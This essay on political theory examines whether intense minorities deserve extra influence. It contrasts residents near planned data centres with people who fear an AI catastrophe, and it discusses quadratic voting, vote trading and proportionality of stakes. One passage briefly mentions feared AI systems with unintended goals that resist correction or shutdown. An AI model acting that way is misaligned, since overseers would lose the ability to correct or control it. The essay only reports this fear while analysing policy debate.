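# Strong beliefs and strong interests in the politics of AI risk

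## Two sources of strong political feeling about AI

In democratic theory, the intensity problem is the question of what should happen when a small group cares a great deal about a decision and a larger group leans the other way but hardly cares. Under ordinary majority rule the larger group wins, because each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Many political theorists are reluctant to accept that result in every case, and some have argued that an intense minority should sometimes get its way.

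Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has produced two kinds of intense minority. People who live beside the site of a planned data centre, a large building full of the computers that AI systems run on, may expect noise and disruption that the rest of the country will escape. Other people have no special exposure of that sort but think advanced AI could well kill everyone, and they want governments to slow its development or control it tightly. Both groups can feel equally strongly, but the usual arguments for listening to an intense minority may not apply equally to both. Those arguments mostly start from cases where people want different things, whereas the second group and its opponents all want to survive.

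### The intensity problem

Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, introduce the problem with an example. Two couples have finished dinner and must choose between playing bridge, seeing a film, listening to chamber music on the radio, and talking. Three of the four have only mild preferences. The fourth, Mr Smith, badly wants to talk. He is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working on an architectural problem, and would join in anything else only grudgingly. Kendall and Carey note that some theorists find the case easy and would give Mr Smith his way, even if the other three all preferred the same thing, because the others would lose almost nothing by giving in and the evening would be less likely to end in a quarrel.

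This reasoning comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition, 2013). Dahl imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large that very strongly prefers another. He thought someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care about equally might find it intolerable in this case, and he doubted that anyone would defend it in every situation. Suppose, for example, that 51 voters would each gain 1 unit of well-being from a policy and 49 would each lose 20. The policy passes, and the majority gains 51 units in total while the minority loses 980.

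Dahl did not think a constitution could fix this. As Casella and Sanchez (2020) summarise him in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, an intense minority should prevail only if it really is intense and the majority really is indifferent, and no realistic rule could secure that. Outsiders cannot easily observe how much people care, somebody would have to decide when the exception applies, and the framers of the American constitution had other aims. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes that their host does not vouch for, adds that he found that neither the courts nor the equal representation of states in the Senate solves the problem. Extra Senate seats help people who live in small states, who are not necessarily the people who care most.

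He did think that politics often solves the problem informally. In Hyland's account of his argument (*Democratic Theory*, 1995), a government's majority is usually a loose coalition of groups with different concerns, so a small, well-organised minority can threaten to pull some of those groups away. The government cannot easily ignore such a minority unless an equally passionate majority opposes it. Seth Hill's *Frustrated Majorities* offers a later version based on elections, in which candidates can be surer of winning the votes of people who care intensely about an issue, so they sometimes side with an intense minority against a milder majority. On either account, strong feeling already brings influence, whatever produced it.

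Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, though their example may suggest otherwise. Their concern is cooperation, and they argue that a political system that fails to draw out the cooperation available to it becomes unstable and defeats its own purposes.

Suppose instead that Mr Smith objects to the film because he believes the cinema roof is about to collapse. He now feels more strongly than before, and with better reason if he is right, but the other three would be sitting under the same roof. When he said he could not bear more chamber music, they could take his word for it because he was the best authority on his own feelings. He is no authority on the roof unless he has inspected it, though his opinion would count for something if he were an architect. The others will want to know why he thinks it will collapse, and their willingness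 to humour a tired guest gives them little help in deciding.

### Intensity, stake, belief and judgement

*Intensity* is how much a person cares about the outcome of a decision, whichever outcome they prefer. Casella and Sanchez represent both preference and intensity with one number for each voter on each proposal. The number's sign shows which outcome the voter prefers, and its size shows the intensity, which they define as how much better off the voter would be if their side won than if it lost.

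That number is hard to measure reliably. Polls often ask whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly", but Kendall and Carey doubted that the replies measure anything a political system could use. Comparing one person's intensity with another's is harder still, and Casella and Sanchez concede that the problem has no fully satisfactory answer. Dahl thought people "must guess intelligently about such things". Douglas Morgan, who reviewed Dahl's book, found Dahl's puzzlement about what to base such guesses on "peculiar".

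A person's *stake* is how much a decision would change their life, for better or worse, whatever they feel about it. Saunders (2011), in *The democratic turnout 'problem'*, holds that where a decision affects some people more than others, there may be good democratic reasons to give those people more influence over it. Intensity of feeling and stake often go together, but not always. A family that has never heard of a plan to reroute a river past its house has a large stake in the plan and no feelings about it. Hyland uses this gap to criticise Dahl's optimism about organised minorities, which holds only if a group whose fundamental interests are at risk almost always notices and comes to care.

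A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. When a belief concerns a possible harm, a probability can express that confidence. Beliefs shape political choices as much as wants do. *Unveiling the Vote*, a 1990 article in the British Journal of Political Science, states the usual assumption of rational choice theory that people mostly choose what best serves their desires according to their beliefs. Two people with identical desires can therefore vote on opposite sides if their beliefs differ. A *judgement* is a vote or an opinion about what is true or what is good for everyone, rather than a statement of what one wants. "I would like a quieter street" states a want, while "the new road will flood the town" is a judgement, so the rest of the town can ask for evidence.

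### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills a very large number of people or permanently takes control from humanity. People who worry about it fear, for example, that developers might build systems that are more capable than humans and have goals their makers did not intend, then lose the ability to correct them or shut them down. They also fear that a small group might use AI to design a weapon, such as an engineered virus, that the group could not have made unaided. Informed people disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the fear. Because people who know the technology about equally well disagree,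 a voter cannot settle the question by asking an expert.

### The demand for precaution

A short formula separates the different reasons why a person might want a precaution, such as a ban on a building or a limit on AI development. Let p be the probability, as the person sees it, that the harm happens if nobody takes the precaution. Let L be the loss the person would suffer if it happens, and c the cost of the precaution to that person. Then

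demand for precaution = p × L − c.

A person wants the precaution if their total is positive and opposes it if the total is negative, and the further the total is from zero, the stronger the feeling. The formula assumes that the precaution works completely, that people weigh a loss in proportion to its probability, and that everyone's losses can be measured on one scale. None of these assumptions is true in practice, and the numbers below are invented, but the formula's basic structure still holds.

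| Person | p | L | c | p × L − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident beside a planned data centre | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Person who fears AI catastrophe | 0.1 | 90 | 1 | 8 |
| Doubter | 0.001 | 90 | 1 | −0.91 |

The resident is nearly certain of a moderate loss, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The fearful person thinks that catastrophe is unlikely but would bring an enormous loss, so the expected loss is also 9 (0.1 × 90). Subtracting the cost of 1 leaves each with a demand of 8. If only intensity matters, the two have an equal claim to be heard.

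The doubter would lose as much as the fearful person if AI went catastrophically wrong, and the precaution would cost him as much, so he differs from her only in p. He mildly opposes the precaution because removing one chance in a thousand of losing 90 is worth only 0.09 to him, which is less than the cost. With these values of L and c, a person switches sides at a probability of c divided by L, which is 1/90, or about 1.1 per cent. If the fearful person and the doubter agreed that the probability was 2 per cent, each would have a demand of 0.8 and they would no longer disagree about the precaution.

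Someone who shares the resident's opinions but lives at the other end of the country also thinks the building will almost certainly be noisy (p = 0.9). This person will never hear it (L = 0), and so has a demand of −1. That is 9 points below the resident's demand, and no evidence will close the gap, because the two already agree about every fact.

People may care more than others about an issue because they have more at stake (*interest-driven intensity*) or because they think a harm that would affect everyone equally is more likely than others think it is (*belief-driven intensity*). As a rough test, a difference in feeling is interest-driven if it would remain once everyone agreed about the facts.

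Most real comparisons mix the two, and the formula can sort out the mixture exactly. For any two people, the gap between their demands is

(average p × difference in L) + (average L × difference in p) − (difference in c).

The difference in L accounts for the whole gap of 9 between the resident and the distant stranger. The difference in p accounts for the whole gap between the fearful person and the doubter, which is 90 × 0.099 = 8.91. Costs count as interests. An AI engineer might share the fearful person's estimate of 0.1 but stand to lose her career if development were halted. If her c is 15, her demand is 9 − 15 = −6, which is 14 points below the fearful person's because the halt would harm her more.

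These labels describe differences between people. A neighbour who lives just as close to the site as the resident but thinks the noise only 30 per cent likely has a demand of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The resident cares more than this neighbour because of a belief, and more than the stranger across the country because of an interest. So a local fight over a data centre can include a dispute about facts, and some people at the planning meeting may be there partly because of their beliefs.

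### "But I would die too"

Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may well object that she does have an interest, and the largest one anybody could have, since she would die along with everybody else. She may ask why she is treated as if she were giving an opinion about somebody else's business.

She is right about the interest, and it explains why she cares, but not why she cares *more than the doubter does*, because he would die too. Human extinction is close to a perfect example of a *common stake*, one that is roughly the same for everyone. There are some differences, since a twenty-year-old has more years to lose than a ninety-year-old, and people with children may count the loss differently. She and the doubter disagree about how large their stakes are, but those stakes match whichever of them is right. If catastrophe is coming, both stand to lose everything, and if it is not, neither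 gains much from the precaution.

The distinction between strong beliefs and strong interests doesn't matter when the only question is whether the government should consider the fearful person's welfare, since it should consider both hers and the doubter's. It begins to matter when she asks for more influence than he has. An argument that gives extra weight to people with more to lose can support the resident's claim against the stranger, but not the fearful person's claim against the doubter. She would need one of the several other arguments available.

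### Caring on behalf of others

Some strong feeling comes from concern for others rather than from a person's factual beliefs or own interests. Two people may agree entirely about how farmers keep hens, yet one spends her weekends campaigning against cages and the other has never given it much thought. Her own stake is no larger than his, but she gives more weight to the harm to the hens. In the formula, she includes the hens' losses in L alongside her own, and he does not.

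Kendall and Carey allow for motives of this kind. They describe a man with his month's pay in his pocket who would like above all to disappear and start again, but goes home to a miserable household out of a sense of duty. They refuse to call going home his "preference", because the word would then lose its ordinary meaning.

Moral concern of this sort also enters the politics of AI. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may still disagree sharply about how much it matters if only one of them counts the billions of people who would never be born. More evidence about AI would not settle that disagreement. The same campaign can therefore involve both a factual dispute and a moral one, and a person may not know which is motivating her.

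### Strong beliefs as a separate problem

James Madison, a principal author of the United States constitution, came close to this distinction in a letter to Thomas Jefferson, which Kendall and Carey quote at length. Madison argued that minorities need protection because interests conflict. Defenders of pure majority rule, he wrote, imagine a society whose members all have the same interests. In such a society their reasoning would be conclusive, because decisions could depend only on "mere opinion concerning the good of the whole", and the majority's voice would be the safest guide. But Madison thought that no such society had ever existed or could exist. The politics of a danger that would kill everyone is a little like the society he dismissed as fictitious, but only a little, because the burden of preventing the danger still falls unevenly.

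The first full modern statement of the problem seems to be *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), by the political theorist Peter Jones. Jones observes that some decisions call for judgements, which should not be described as preferences at all. In other decisions people do have conflicting preferences, but because they hold different beliefs about whether a policy would work or would be right, and their underlying wants may be the same. He doubts that the strength of a judgement or belief should count in a decision in the way that the strength of a want ideally should.

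Jones's "strong beliefs" cover more than the probability of a harm. They include beliefs about whether a policy works, which the simple formula assumed. A person might accept the fearful person's estimate of 0.1 but think that a proposed law would remove only a tenth of the danger. The law is then worth 0.01 × 90 − 1 = −0.1 to him, so he opposes it even though he is as frightened as she is. Jones's term also includes beliefs about whether a policy is right, so Jones would count the campaigner against cages as having a strong belief. The term "belief-driven intensity" is narrower and excludes the campaigner.

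He also questions three procedures that give intensity weight in politics: pressure groups, vote trading (giving up a vote on one issue to win support on another) and point voting (spreading a fixed stock of points over several issues). He asks how far each is open to criticism for failing to distinguish intense wants from strong beliefs. The resident and the fearful person, for example, each have a demand of 8, so they would march, bargain or spend points to about the same extent, and a legislator or an official counting the points would see their demands as equal. More recent voting rules that measure intensity, such as those Casella and Sanchez tested, have the same problem.

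If a minority should sometimes prevail because it cares more than the majority does, should it still prevail when it cares more only because it believes something the majority disputes?

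## The view that strong feeling counts whatever its source

One view is that a government should respond to how much people care without asking why. A minority that cares much more than the majority should sometimes get its way, whether its members live beside a building site or fear for the human race. Writers rarely defend this view explicitly, but it underlies most of the devices that economists and political scientists have proposed for helping intense minorities, because those devices take account of how strongly people feel but not why.

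### Reasons not to ask why people care

A government that wanted to treat strong feelings based on interests differently from those based on beliefs would need someone to tell them apart. Dahl doubted that outsiders can observe even how much people care, and their reasons are harder to see. A nurses' union that opposes the use of AI in hospitals may be worried about jobs, patients or both, and its members need not agree. Whoever did the sorting would also gain a good deal of power. An official could classify a developer's worry about lost revenue as an interest and a campaigner's worry about extinction as a belief, and so give the developer more weight without looking at the evidence about AI. Campaigners would soon learn to emphasize their own distress instead of their reasons.

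One idea of political equality also supports this view. Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl, in *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, propose that people have equal power when each can impose the same burden on everyone else. If that is right, each person has an allowance of influence and may use it as she likes. A voter who uses all of hers on AI gives up her say over schools and taxes, and nobody needs to know whether fear or self-interest motivated her.

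People who feel strongly and lose can also be dangerous. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, notes that Dahl traced the American Civil War to intense preferences about what should happen to the western lands. Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, argue that Egyptian liberals turned against democracy during Mohamed Morsi's presidency because its institutions did not protect them. People with strong beliefs may be the hardest to reconcile to losing, since someone who thinks that a lost vote means everybody's death will take little comfort from winning the next one. But this argument favours whoever can do the most damage. The quarrel over the western lands was largely about whether slavery would spread there, and the slaveholders' strong feelings were not a good reason to allow it.

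The best argument for the view is that welfare is lost when a lukewarm majority outvotes a passionate minority. Posner and Weyl illustrate the loss with an imagined town that votes on a park. Ten thousand people, many of them elderly or with young children, value the park at $100 each, and 11,000 would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority blocks the park, and the town forgoes a net gain of $978,000.

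### Vote trading

Legislators can correct some of these results by bargaining. If one cares a great deal about a harbour and little about a school, and another the reverse, each can vote for the other's project and both get what matters most to them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the practice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* they argue that a measure may attract 51 per cent support, little of it intense, and that a very little vote trading will then defeat it. If the measure would damage a minority, for example, members of Congress who support the minority would promise votes on other bills in return for votes against it. In another chapter, *The Structure of the Models*, they add that votes have economic value, so a market in them tends to appear unless strong legal or moral prohibitions stop it.

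The political theorist Jon Elster (1986) grants that vote trading may capture some of the strength of people's preferences, though with drawbacks. One obvious drawback is that a group needs to win over only enough opponents to reach a majority and can ignore the losses of everyone else.

### One bonus vote

Millions of ordinary voters cannot easily bargain with one another. As a simpler alternative, Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose giving each voter an extra vote when several unrelated referendums appear on the same ballot. Voters cast their usual vote on each referendum and can use the extra one on any of them. The side with more votes wins each referendum. In the basic model, where voters' feelings follow the same pattern on every proposal, voters do best by using the extra vote on the issue they care about most.

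A voter gains influence over her favourite issue but faces more uncertainty on the others, where other people's bonus votes may outweigh her single vote. The bonus should therefore not be worth too much. For four proposals, with intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Casella and Gelman's formula implies that a bonus worth one ordinary vote improves on majority rule by about 6 per cent of majority rule's advantage over tossing a coin. A bonus worth five ordinary votes does about 4 per cent worse than majority rule on the same measure.

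In a very large electorate, these gains per voter shrink towards zero if neither side of any proposal cares systematically more than the other. They persist if the electorate splits evenly and one side generally feels more strongly. Casella and Gelman defend the assumption of an even split with a study of more than 800 Californian ballot propositions. They say that bonus votes can also help a strongly affected minority against a less affected majority, but one extra vote each will not help a small minority much.

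### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people express much finer differences in how strongly they feel. Posner and Weyl begin with a cruder rule, under which anybody may buy votes from the government at $1 each and the person with the most intense preference decides the outcome. In their example, Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and Con would lose $50. Each thinks that one more vote raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. A vote is therefore worth $10 to Pro and 50 cents to Con, so Pro buys many votes at $1 and Con buys none. Thirty people like Con would together lose $1,500, more than Pro would gain, but they would still buy no votes.

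Under quadratic voting the price of v votes is v squared. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The money goes back to all voters in equal shares. To see why people then vote roughly in proportion to how much they care, let V be what winning is worth to a voter and q the chance that one more vote changes the result. An extra vote is worth q × V to her. The cost of an extra vote rises steadily, and when she already has v votes it is about 2v. She keeps buying until cost and benefit meet:

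2v = q × V, so v = q × V / 2.

If q is the same for everyone, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, so counting the votes adds up the intensities. This doesn't hold for other prices. If v votes cost v cubed, a person who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, state the general result that only a quadratic cost makes the price of the next vote rise linearly.

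Posner and Weyl illustrate the rule with thirty people in three groups of ten. Each member of Anne's group would gain $1,600 from a project, while each member of Bruce's group would lose $800 and each member of Carla's would lose $400. Under majority rule, the project fails by 20 votes to 10. If an extra vote has a one in a hundred chance of being decisive, each member of Anne's group buys 8 votes, each member of Bruce's buys 4 and each member of Carla's buys 2, so the project passes by 80 votes to 60. The thirty people are better off in total, although the members of Bruce's and Carla's groups lose far more than the few dollars they get back.

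The proof depends on everyone sharing the same q, which is a fair approximation in a large electorate. In a small one, a voter with unusually strong feelings knows that she is unusual and judges the chance of a tie differently from her neighbours. Money is a bigger difficulty, because a dollar means less to a rich voter, so she will buy more votes for the same strength of feeling. Lalley and Weyl's version uses "voice credits" instead. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any absolute measure of how much people care. Votes then show only which issues matter more to a person than others. Accordingly, Immorlica and colleagues find that in their model, if there is only one issue to decide, equal power leads to the median of what people want, and the strength of their feelings makes no difference.

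Casella and Sanchez tested simplified forms of both schemes in 2016 on 647 Californians recruited online. The participants voted on four real ballot proposals, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing, and divided 100 points among them to show how important each was. Roughly half then received a bonus vote. The others, who used the quadratic scheme, chose between spreading ordinary votes over all four proposals and casting fewer, heavier ones. In both groups, every proposal had the same result as under majority rule. Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections for each group by drawing voters at random from their data. The minority won at least one proposal in 35 per cent of the simulated elections with bonus votes and 30 per cent with quadratic voting. Bonus votes achieved 85 per cent of the possible gain over coin-tossing, compared with 71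 per cent for majority rule in the same sample. Quadratic voting achieved 98 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for majority rule.

The differences in average gain were not statistically significant, and some minority victories made the group worse off, as measured by its own points. A more important limit here is that the test did not separate strong interests from strong beliefs. The survey question was "How important is this issue to you?", so a teacher who could lose a job and a parent with a theory about what makes schools good could both give the tenure proposal 80 points.

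### Elections

Hill argues that ordinary elections can achieve something similar without any new rule. His model has three voters and two candidates who want only votes. Two voters want one policy and the third wants the opposite. Each voter's intensity is either 1 or some number above 2. The candidates know what each voter wants but not how strongly. A random element in each vote represents everything else that voters consider, such as a candidate's character.

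Because of the random element, taking a voter's side on the policy raises a candidate's chance of getting that vote in proportion to how much the voter cares. If the third voter's intensity is above 2 and the other two voters' intensities add up to 2, siding with her gains more expected votes than it loses. A candidate who is trying only to win therefore behaves as if adding up intensities, and the majority doesn't get the policy it wants.

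The candidates first have to learn which voters care strongly. Everyone has a reason to claim strong feelings, so in the model voters show theirs by spending money or effort before the candidates choose policies. Voters with mild feelings would not find this worthwhile. Hill finds three stable patterns. In one, only intense members of the minority act, and each has to spend a lot. In another, intense voters on both sides act, and each spends less. In the third, part of the majority never acts. When the minority cares enough, total welfare is higher than it would be without such action, even after subtracting what people spent, though the majority is still worse off.

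Hill's book tested the argument on American politics, including the dispute over embryonic stem cell research. It used survey answers such as "strongly agree", the kind that Kendall and Carey distrusted, and people's reports of political acts that took money or time. These measures are better at explaining why a majority lost than at predicting which majority will lose next. Politicians also often misread their constituents, though the model assumes that candidates know exactly what voters want. Money and time are uneven measures of how strongly people feel. A $50 donation means more from a nurse than from an investor, and someone with no money or time to spare looks as though she does not care. If protests turn violent, the harm to bystanders also reduces the welfare gain.

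Hill suggests that people sometimes make biased factual claims, such as wrongly saying that the economy did badly under a president they oppose, because making them involves a sacrifice and so shows how much they care. If so, someone who says that AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone may partly be expressing how badly she wants the government to act.

### A hundred people and one catastrophe

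Suppose a catastrophe would take 100 units of well-being from each of 100 people, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it would take 5 from each. Ten of them put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and the other ninety put it at 1 per cent. By the formula p × L − c, each of the ten has a demand of 50 − 5 = 45, and each of the ninety has a demand of 1 − 5 = −4.

| Rule | For | Against | Result |
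|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 90 | Rejected |
| One bonus vote, if only the ten use theirs here | 20 | 90 | Rejected |
| Quadratic voting, with q = 0.1 | 22.5 | 18 | Adopted |
| Adding up intensities | 450 | 360 | Adopted |

The quadratic figures come from the formula v = q × V / 2, which gives each of the ten 2.25 votes and each of the ninety 0.2, assuming people can buy fractions of a vote. With a budget of 100 credits each, the ten could spend everything on this issue and cast 10 votes each, or 100 in total. They would win 100 to 90 if each of the ninety spent one credit, but lose by about 127 to 100 if each of the ninety spent two.

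The totals in the last row favour the precaution by 90. The same figure comes out if the group simply averages its beliefs and acts on the result. The average probability is (10 × 50 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 5.9 per cent. At that probability the precaution saves each person 5.9 units and costs 5, a gain of 0.9, or 90 for the whole group. This is no coincidence. When everyone has the same L and c, the sum of the demands is

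n × (average p × L − c),

where n is the number of people. So where stakes are equal, counting intensity amounts to averaging beliefs. Majority rule also acts on a single probability in this case, namely the median, which is 1 per cent here. The group should take the precaution if the risk is above 5 per cent, so everything depends on whether it follows the mean or the median.

That makes the view more defensible than one might expect. Averaging is a reasonable way to combine a group's estimates, and it stops ninety people from ignoring the fears of the other ten. But the mean is very sensitive to a few high numbers. If the ten had said 40 per cent instead of 50, the average would have been 4.9 per cent and the precaution would not have passed. A national policy should not depend on that difference, because few people can say with much confidence whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe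 is 40 or 50 per cent.

The surplus of 90 also doesn't measure anybody's actual welfare. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the precaution saves the group 100 units in expectation and costs 500, a loss of 400. If the true risk is 50 per cent, it brings a gain of 4,500. When Posner and Weyl claim that quadratic voting makes a group as well off as possible, they assume that each person's V is what the outcome is really worth to that person. Here each V depends on a guess about the risk, and at most one of the two guesses can be right.

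### When some people have more to lose

The averaging result no longer holds when L varies. Suppose the ten worried people are old, and each would lose 50 units in a catastrophe because they have fewer years left. Each now has a demand of 25 − 5 = 20, so the total in favour is 200. The total against is still 360, so the precaution fails, although nobody's evidence or opinion has changed.

Adding up the demands now weights each person's probability by that person's L, which gives an average of 3.6 per cent instead of the plain average of 5.9 per cent. The group would lose 9,500 units in a catastrophe, so the precaution, at a total cost of 500, is worthwhile if the risk is above 5.3 per cent. It would therefore be justified under the plain average but not under the weighted one. The old people's opinions about the danger counted half as much as the others' only because they had less to lose.

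The distortion goes the other way if the worried people care more. If each of the ten had an L of 200, perhaps because they were thinking of their grandchildren, the weighted average would be 9.9 per cent. Someone who counts billions of unborn people and puts L at 10,000 would have a hundred times her neighbour's say over whether AI systems are likely to escape human control. That is a question about machines, and caring about the unborn doesn't make her better qualified to answer it. An official could avoid the problem by combining the estimates of p before bringing in the losses, but in votes, bargains and donations p and L are already multiplied together.

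### Jones's objection

In *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making*, Jones criticises the usual devices for failing to distinguish intense wants from strong beliefs. Giving something to a person who badly wants it does more good than giving it to someone who hardly minds, so the strength of a want is itself a reason to satisfy it. The strength of a belief is not itself a reason to act on it, since Mr Smith's certainty that the cinema roof would fall could not make the roof any weaker.

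Buchanan and Tullock observe in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution* that people had come to accept pressure groups as inevitable, if not desirable, and that most attempts to study their role had stalled over how to define the public interest. A group that raises a million dollars has shown that its members care, but you can't tell from the amount whether they are protecting their incomes or trying to save the world. Similarly, a legislator who trades his vote on an AI bill wants to know what he will get in return and has no reason to ask whether the other legislator's fears are sound.

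The price in quadratic voting usefully discourages people from pretending to care, but it does nothing about honest mistakes. Lalley and Weyl hope that the rule will help democracies take account of both intensity of preference and knowledge, but in the hundred-person example it would reflect knowledge poorly. Suppose an expert spends years studying the danger and concludes that the risk is 6 per cent. Her demand is 6 − 5 = 1, so she buys 0.05 votes. Someone who says 50 per cent after watching one film buys 2.25, which is 45 times as many. An expert whose estimate is close to the break-even point will buy almost no votes, however good her reasons.

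Posner and Weyl seem to expect that strong interests will usually outweigh strong convictions. They think that people generally feel more strongly about matters close to their everyday lives than about moral or ideological questions. Their main real-world case is Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 by 52 per cent to 48. They suppose that gay and lesbian voters, about 4 per cent of the population, all opposed the ban and would each have paid $20,000 on average to defeat it. Without those voters the ban led by 52 to 44, and Posner and Weyl suppose that the 8 per cent who made up this lead would each have paid $6,000 on average to pass it. With a one in a thousand chance that an extra vote mattered, each of the first group buys ten votes and each of the second buys three, so the ban fails. Interests may have outweighed convictions in the case of marriage, although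 Posner and Weyl made up the dollar figures. That is a much less safe assumption about AI, where the belief in question is that everyone may die.

### Whether every interest rests on a belief

A defender of the view can reply that Jones's distinction does not hold, because interests move people to act only through their beliefs. If depending on a belief disqualified an intense feeling, every intense feeling would be disqualified. *Unveiling the vote* assumes that people act on their beliefs as well as their desires, and this applies as much to the resident beside the data centre as to the person who fears extinction. The resident has not heard the building yet, but she believes that it will be noisy, that the noise will reach her bedroom and that she will not get used to it. Similarly, the parents who want a park believe that their children will play there.

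The premise is true. Every demand for precaution depends on a judgment of how likely the harm is, and no official could separate a person's interests from their beliefs and count only the interests. But Jones needs only to explain why one person feels more strongly than another, not to find interests free of belief. If the resident and a distant stranger agreed about the noise, the resident would still care more, whereas if the ten and the ninety in the hundred-person example agreed about the risk, they would want the same thing.

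People are also better placed to judge some of their beliefs than others. The parents are probably the best judges of how often they will take their children to the park. The resident is the best judge of how much noise bothers her, but she has no special knowledge of how far the sound of cooling fans travels, and an engineer with a meter could correct her. The person who fears AI likewise has no special knowledge of how dangerous it is and could be corrected. A single complaint can therefore contain both wants and beliefs, which makes Jones's distinction harder to apply but not invalid.

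If the engineer shows that the resident will hear nothing, her demand of 8 turns into −1, and blocking the building for her sake would have made other people worse off without benefiting her. Since interests rest on beliefs, it makes more sense to check the facts behind strong interests too than to accept strong beliefs unexamined. For a data centre this is fairly easy, because someone can measure the noise at an existing one.

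## The view that only unequal stakes earn extra influence

Another view is that people deserve extra influence over a decision only when it would affect them more than it affects other people. On this view, the resident beside the data centre may deserve a larger say, but the person who fears extinction does not.

### The proportionality principle

The philosopher Brighouse and the economist Fleurbaey give a well-known statement of this view in their 2010 article *Democracy and Proportionality*. They propose that "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." They count as stakes whatever makes a life go well, not only money. They add that in typical applications of the principle, feeling strongly about an issue "does not suffice" for additional power.

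Equal votes fit the proportionality principle when stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is a reasonable assumption for national elections. When stakes differ, the principle calls for votes to differ too, with some power for everyone who has a stake and none for anyone else. Democratic theorists have a similar idea, the *all-affected principle*. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) uses a version in which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. That version determines who takes part but not how much each vote should count, whereas the proportionality principle covers both.

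The result of a vote can depend on who takes part. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, describes the City of Stockholm's 2006 referendum on making a congestion tax permanent. About 53 per cent of the valid votes in the city were in favour. Commuters from outside the city complained that the tax would affect them too, and 14 of the surrounding municipalities held their own votes. If all the votes had been counted together, about 52.5 per cent would have been against.

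Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that familiar institutions already roughly follow the principle. Towns run their own local affairs because outsiders have little at stake in them. Individual rights are the extreme case, in which one person decides because only she has a stake, as with what she thinks or where she lives.

### Respect, autonomy and better outcomes

Many people defend "one person, one vote" as a way of showing everyone equal respect. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, for instance, holds that a community considers everyone's interests equally only if its members have equal power over the matters they must decide together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey share the aim but think the argument works only where stakes are about equal. They argue that when a decision would ruin one voter and barely touch another, equal votes give the two voters' interests unequal consideration, because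 "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes". If the whole nation voted on every village's affairs, it would treat all the villages equally but show each of them little respect.

Defenders of this view also appeal to autonomy, or control over one's own life. If everybody had an equal vote on everything, including other people's private business, everyone would have equally little control. People gain control when they have more say over what affects them most. Berndt Rasmussen's example of a pub shows how equal votes can deny people this control. The customers form three groups of about equal size. One desperately wants to watch a football match instead of golf, one cannot accept an entrance fee, and one is allergic to smoke. On each question the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite, so the pub shows the golf, charges the fee and allows smoking, and nobody comes. If each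 group had 5 votes on its own question and 1 on each of the others, it would win its own question by 5 to 2.

Their remaining argument is a short proof that weighted votes produce better results. Suppose three people must decide whether to build a ramp. One uses a wheelchair and would gain 5 units of well-being. The other two would each lose 2 units because of the cost. Under simple majority rule the ramp fails by two votes to one, although it would have raised total well-being by 5 − 4 = 1. If each person instead gets one vote for each unit she stands to gain or lose, the wheelchair user casts 5 votes, the others cast 4 between them, and the ramp passes.

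If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes and everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the votes in favour add up to the total gain and the votes against add up to the total loss. A proposal therefore passes exactly when the gains are larger than the losses, however many people are on each side. With more than two options, officials would have to set new weights for each pair, since a person may have a lot at stake between A and B but hardly anything between B and C.

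The theorem also covers people who think that gains to the badly off matter more. Officials would convert each person's well-being into a number that rises more slowly the better off she is, such as the square root of her well-being, and measure stakes in those numbers. A poor person who goes from 1 unit to 4 has a stake of 2 − 1 = 1. A rich person with 81 units would have to reach 100 to have the same stake, since 10 − 9 = 1.

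Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know the size of everyone's stakes still need a vote to choose the best option, because the weights don't show which option is better for each person. Officials may know that a choice between two kinds of ramp matters a great deal to wheelchair users and hardly at all to other people, yet not know which kind wheelchair users prefer. But the theorem assumes that people vote for what is in fact better for them. If the wheelchair user is wrong about which ramp she can use, her 5 votes go to the wrong ramp.

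### Neighbours, workers and everyone else

Everyone has the same stake in avoiding extinction, so under the proportionality principle those who fear it get no more votes than those who do not. But a farmer in Peru would die just as surely as a programmer in California, so he has as good a claim as she does to a say over what Californian companies build. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that the principle "cries out" for some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences. So the principle, taken seriously, would change AI politics mainly by giving votes to billions of people abroad.

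The resident beside the planned data centre has a better claim to extra votes, though only on some questions. She has a large stake in whether the company builds on her street or in another county, but none in a choice between two distant sites. Her stake in a law that requires companies to test new AI models for dangerous abilities is the same as everyone else's. Workers can make similar claims. A translator whose employer plans to replace her with software has more at stake in a law on dismissals than a plumber does.

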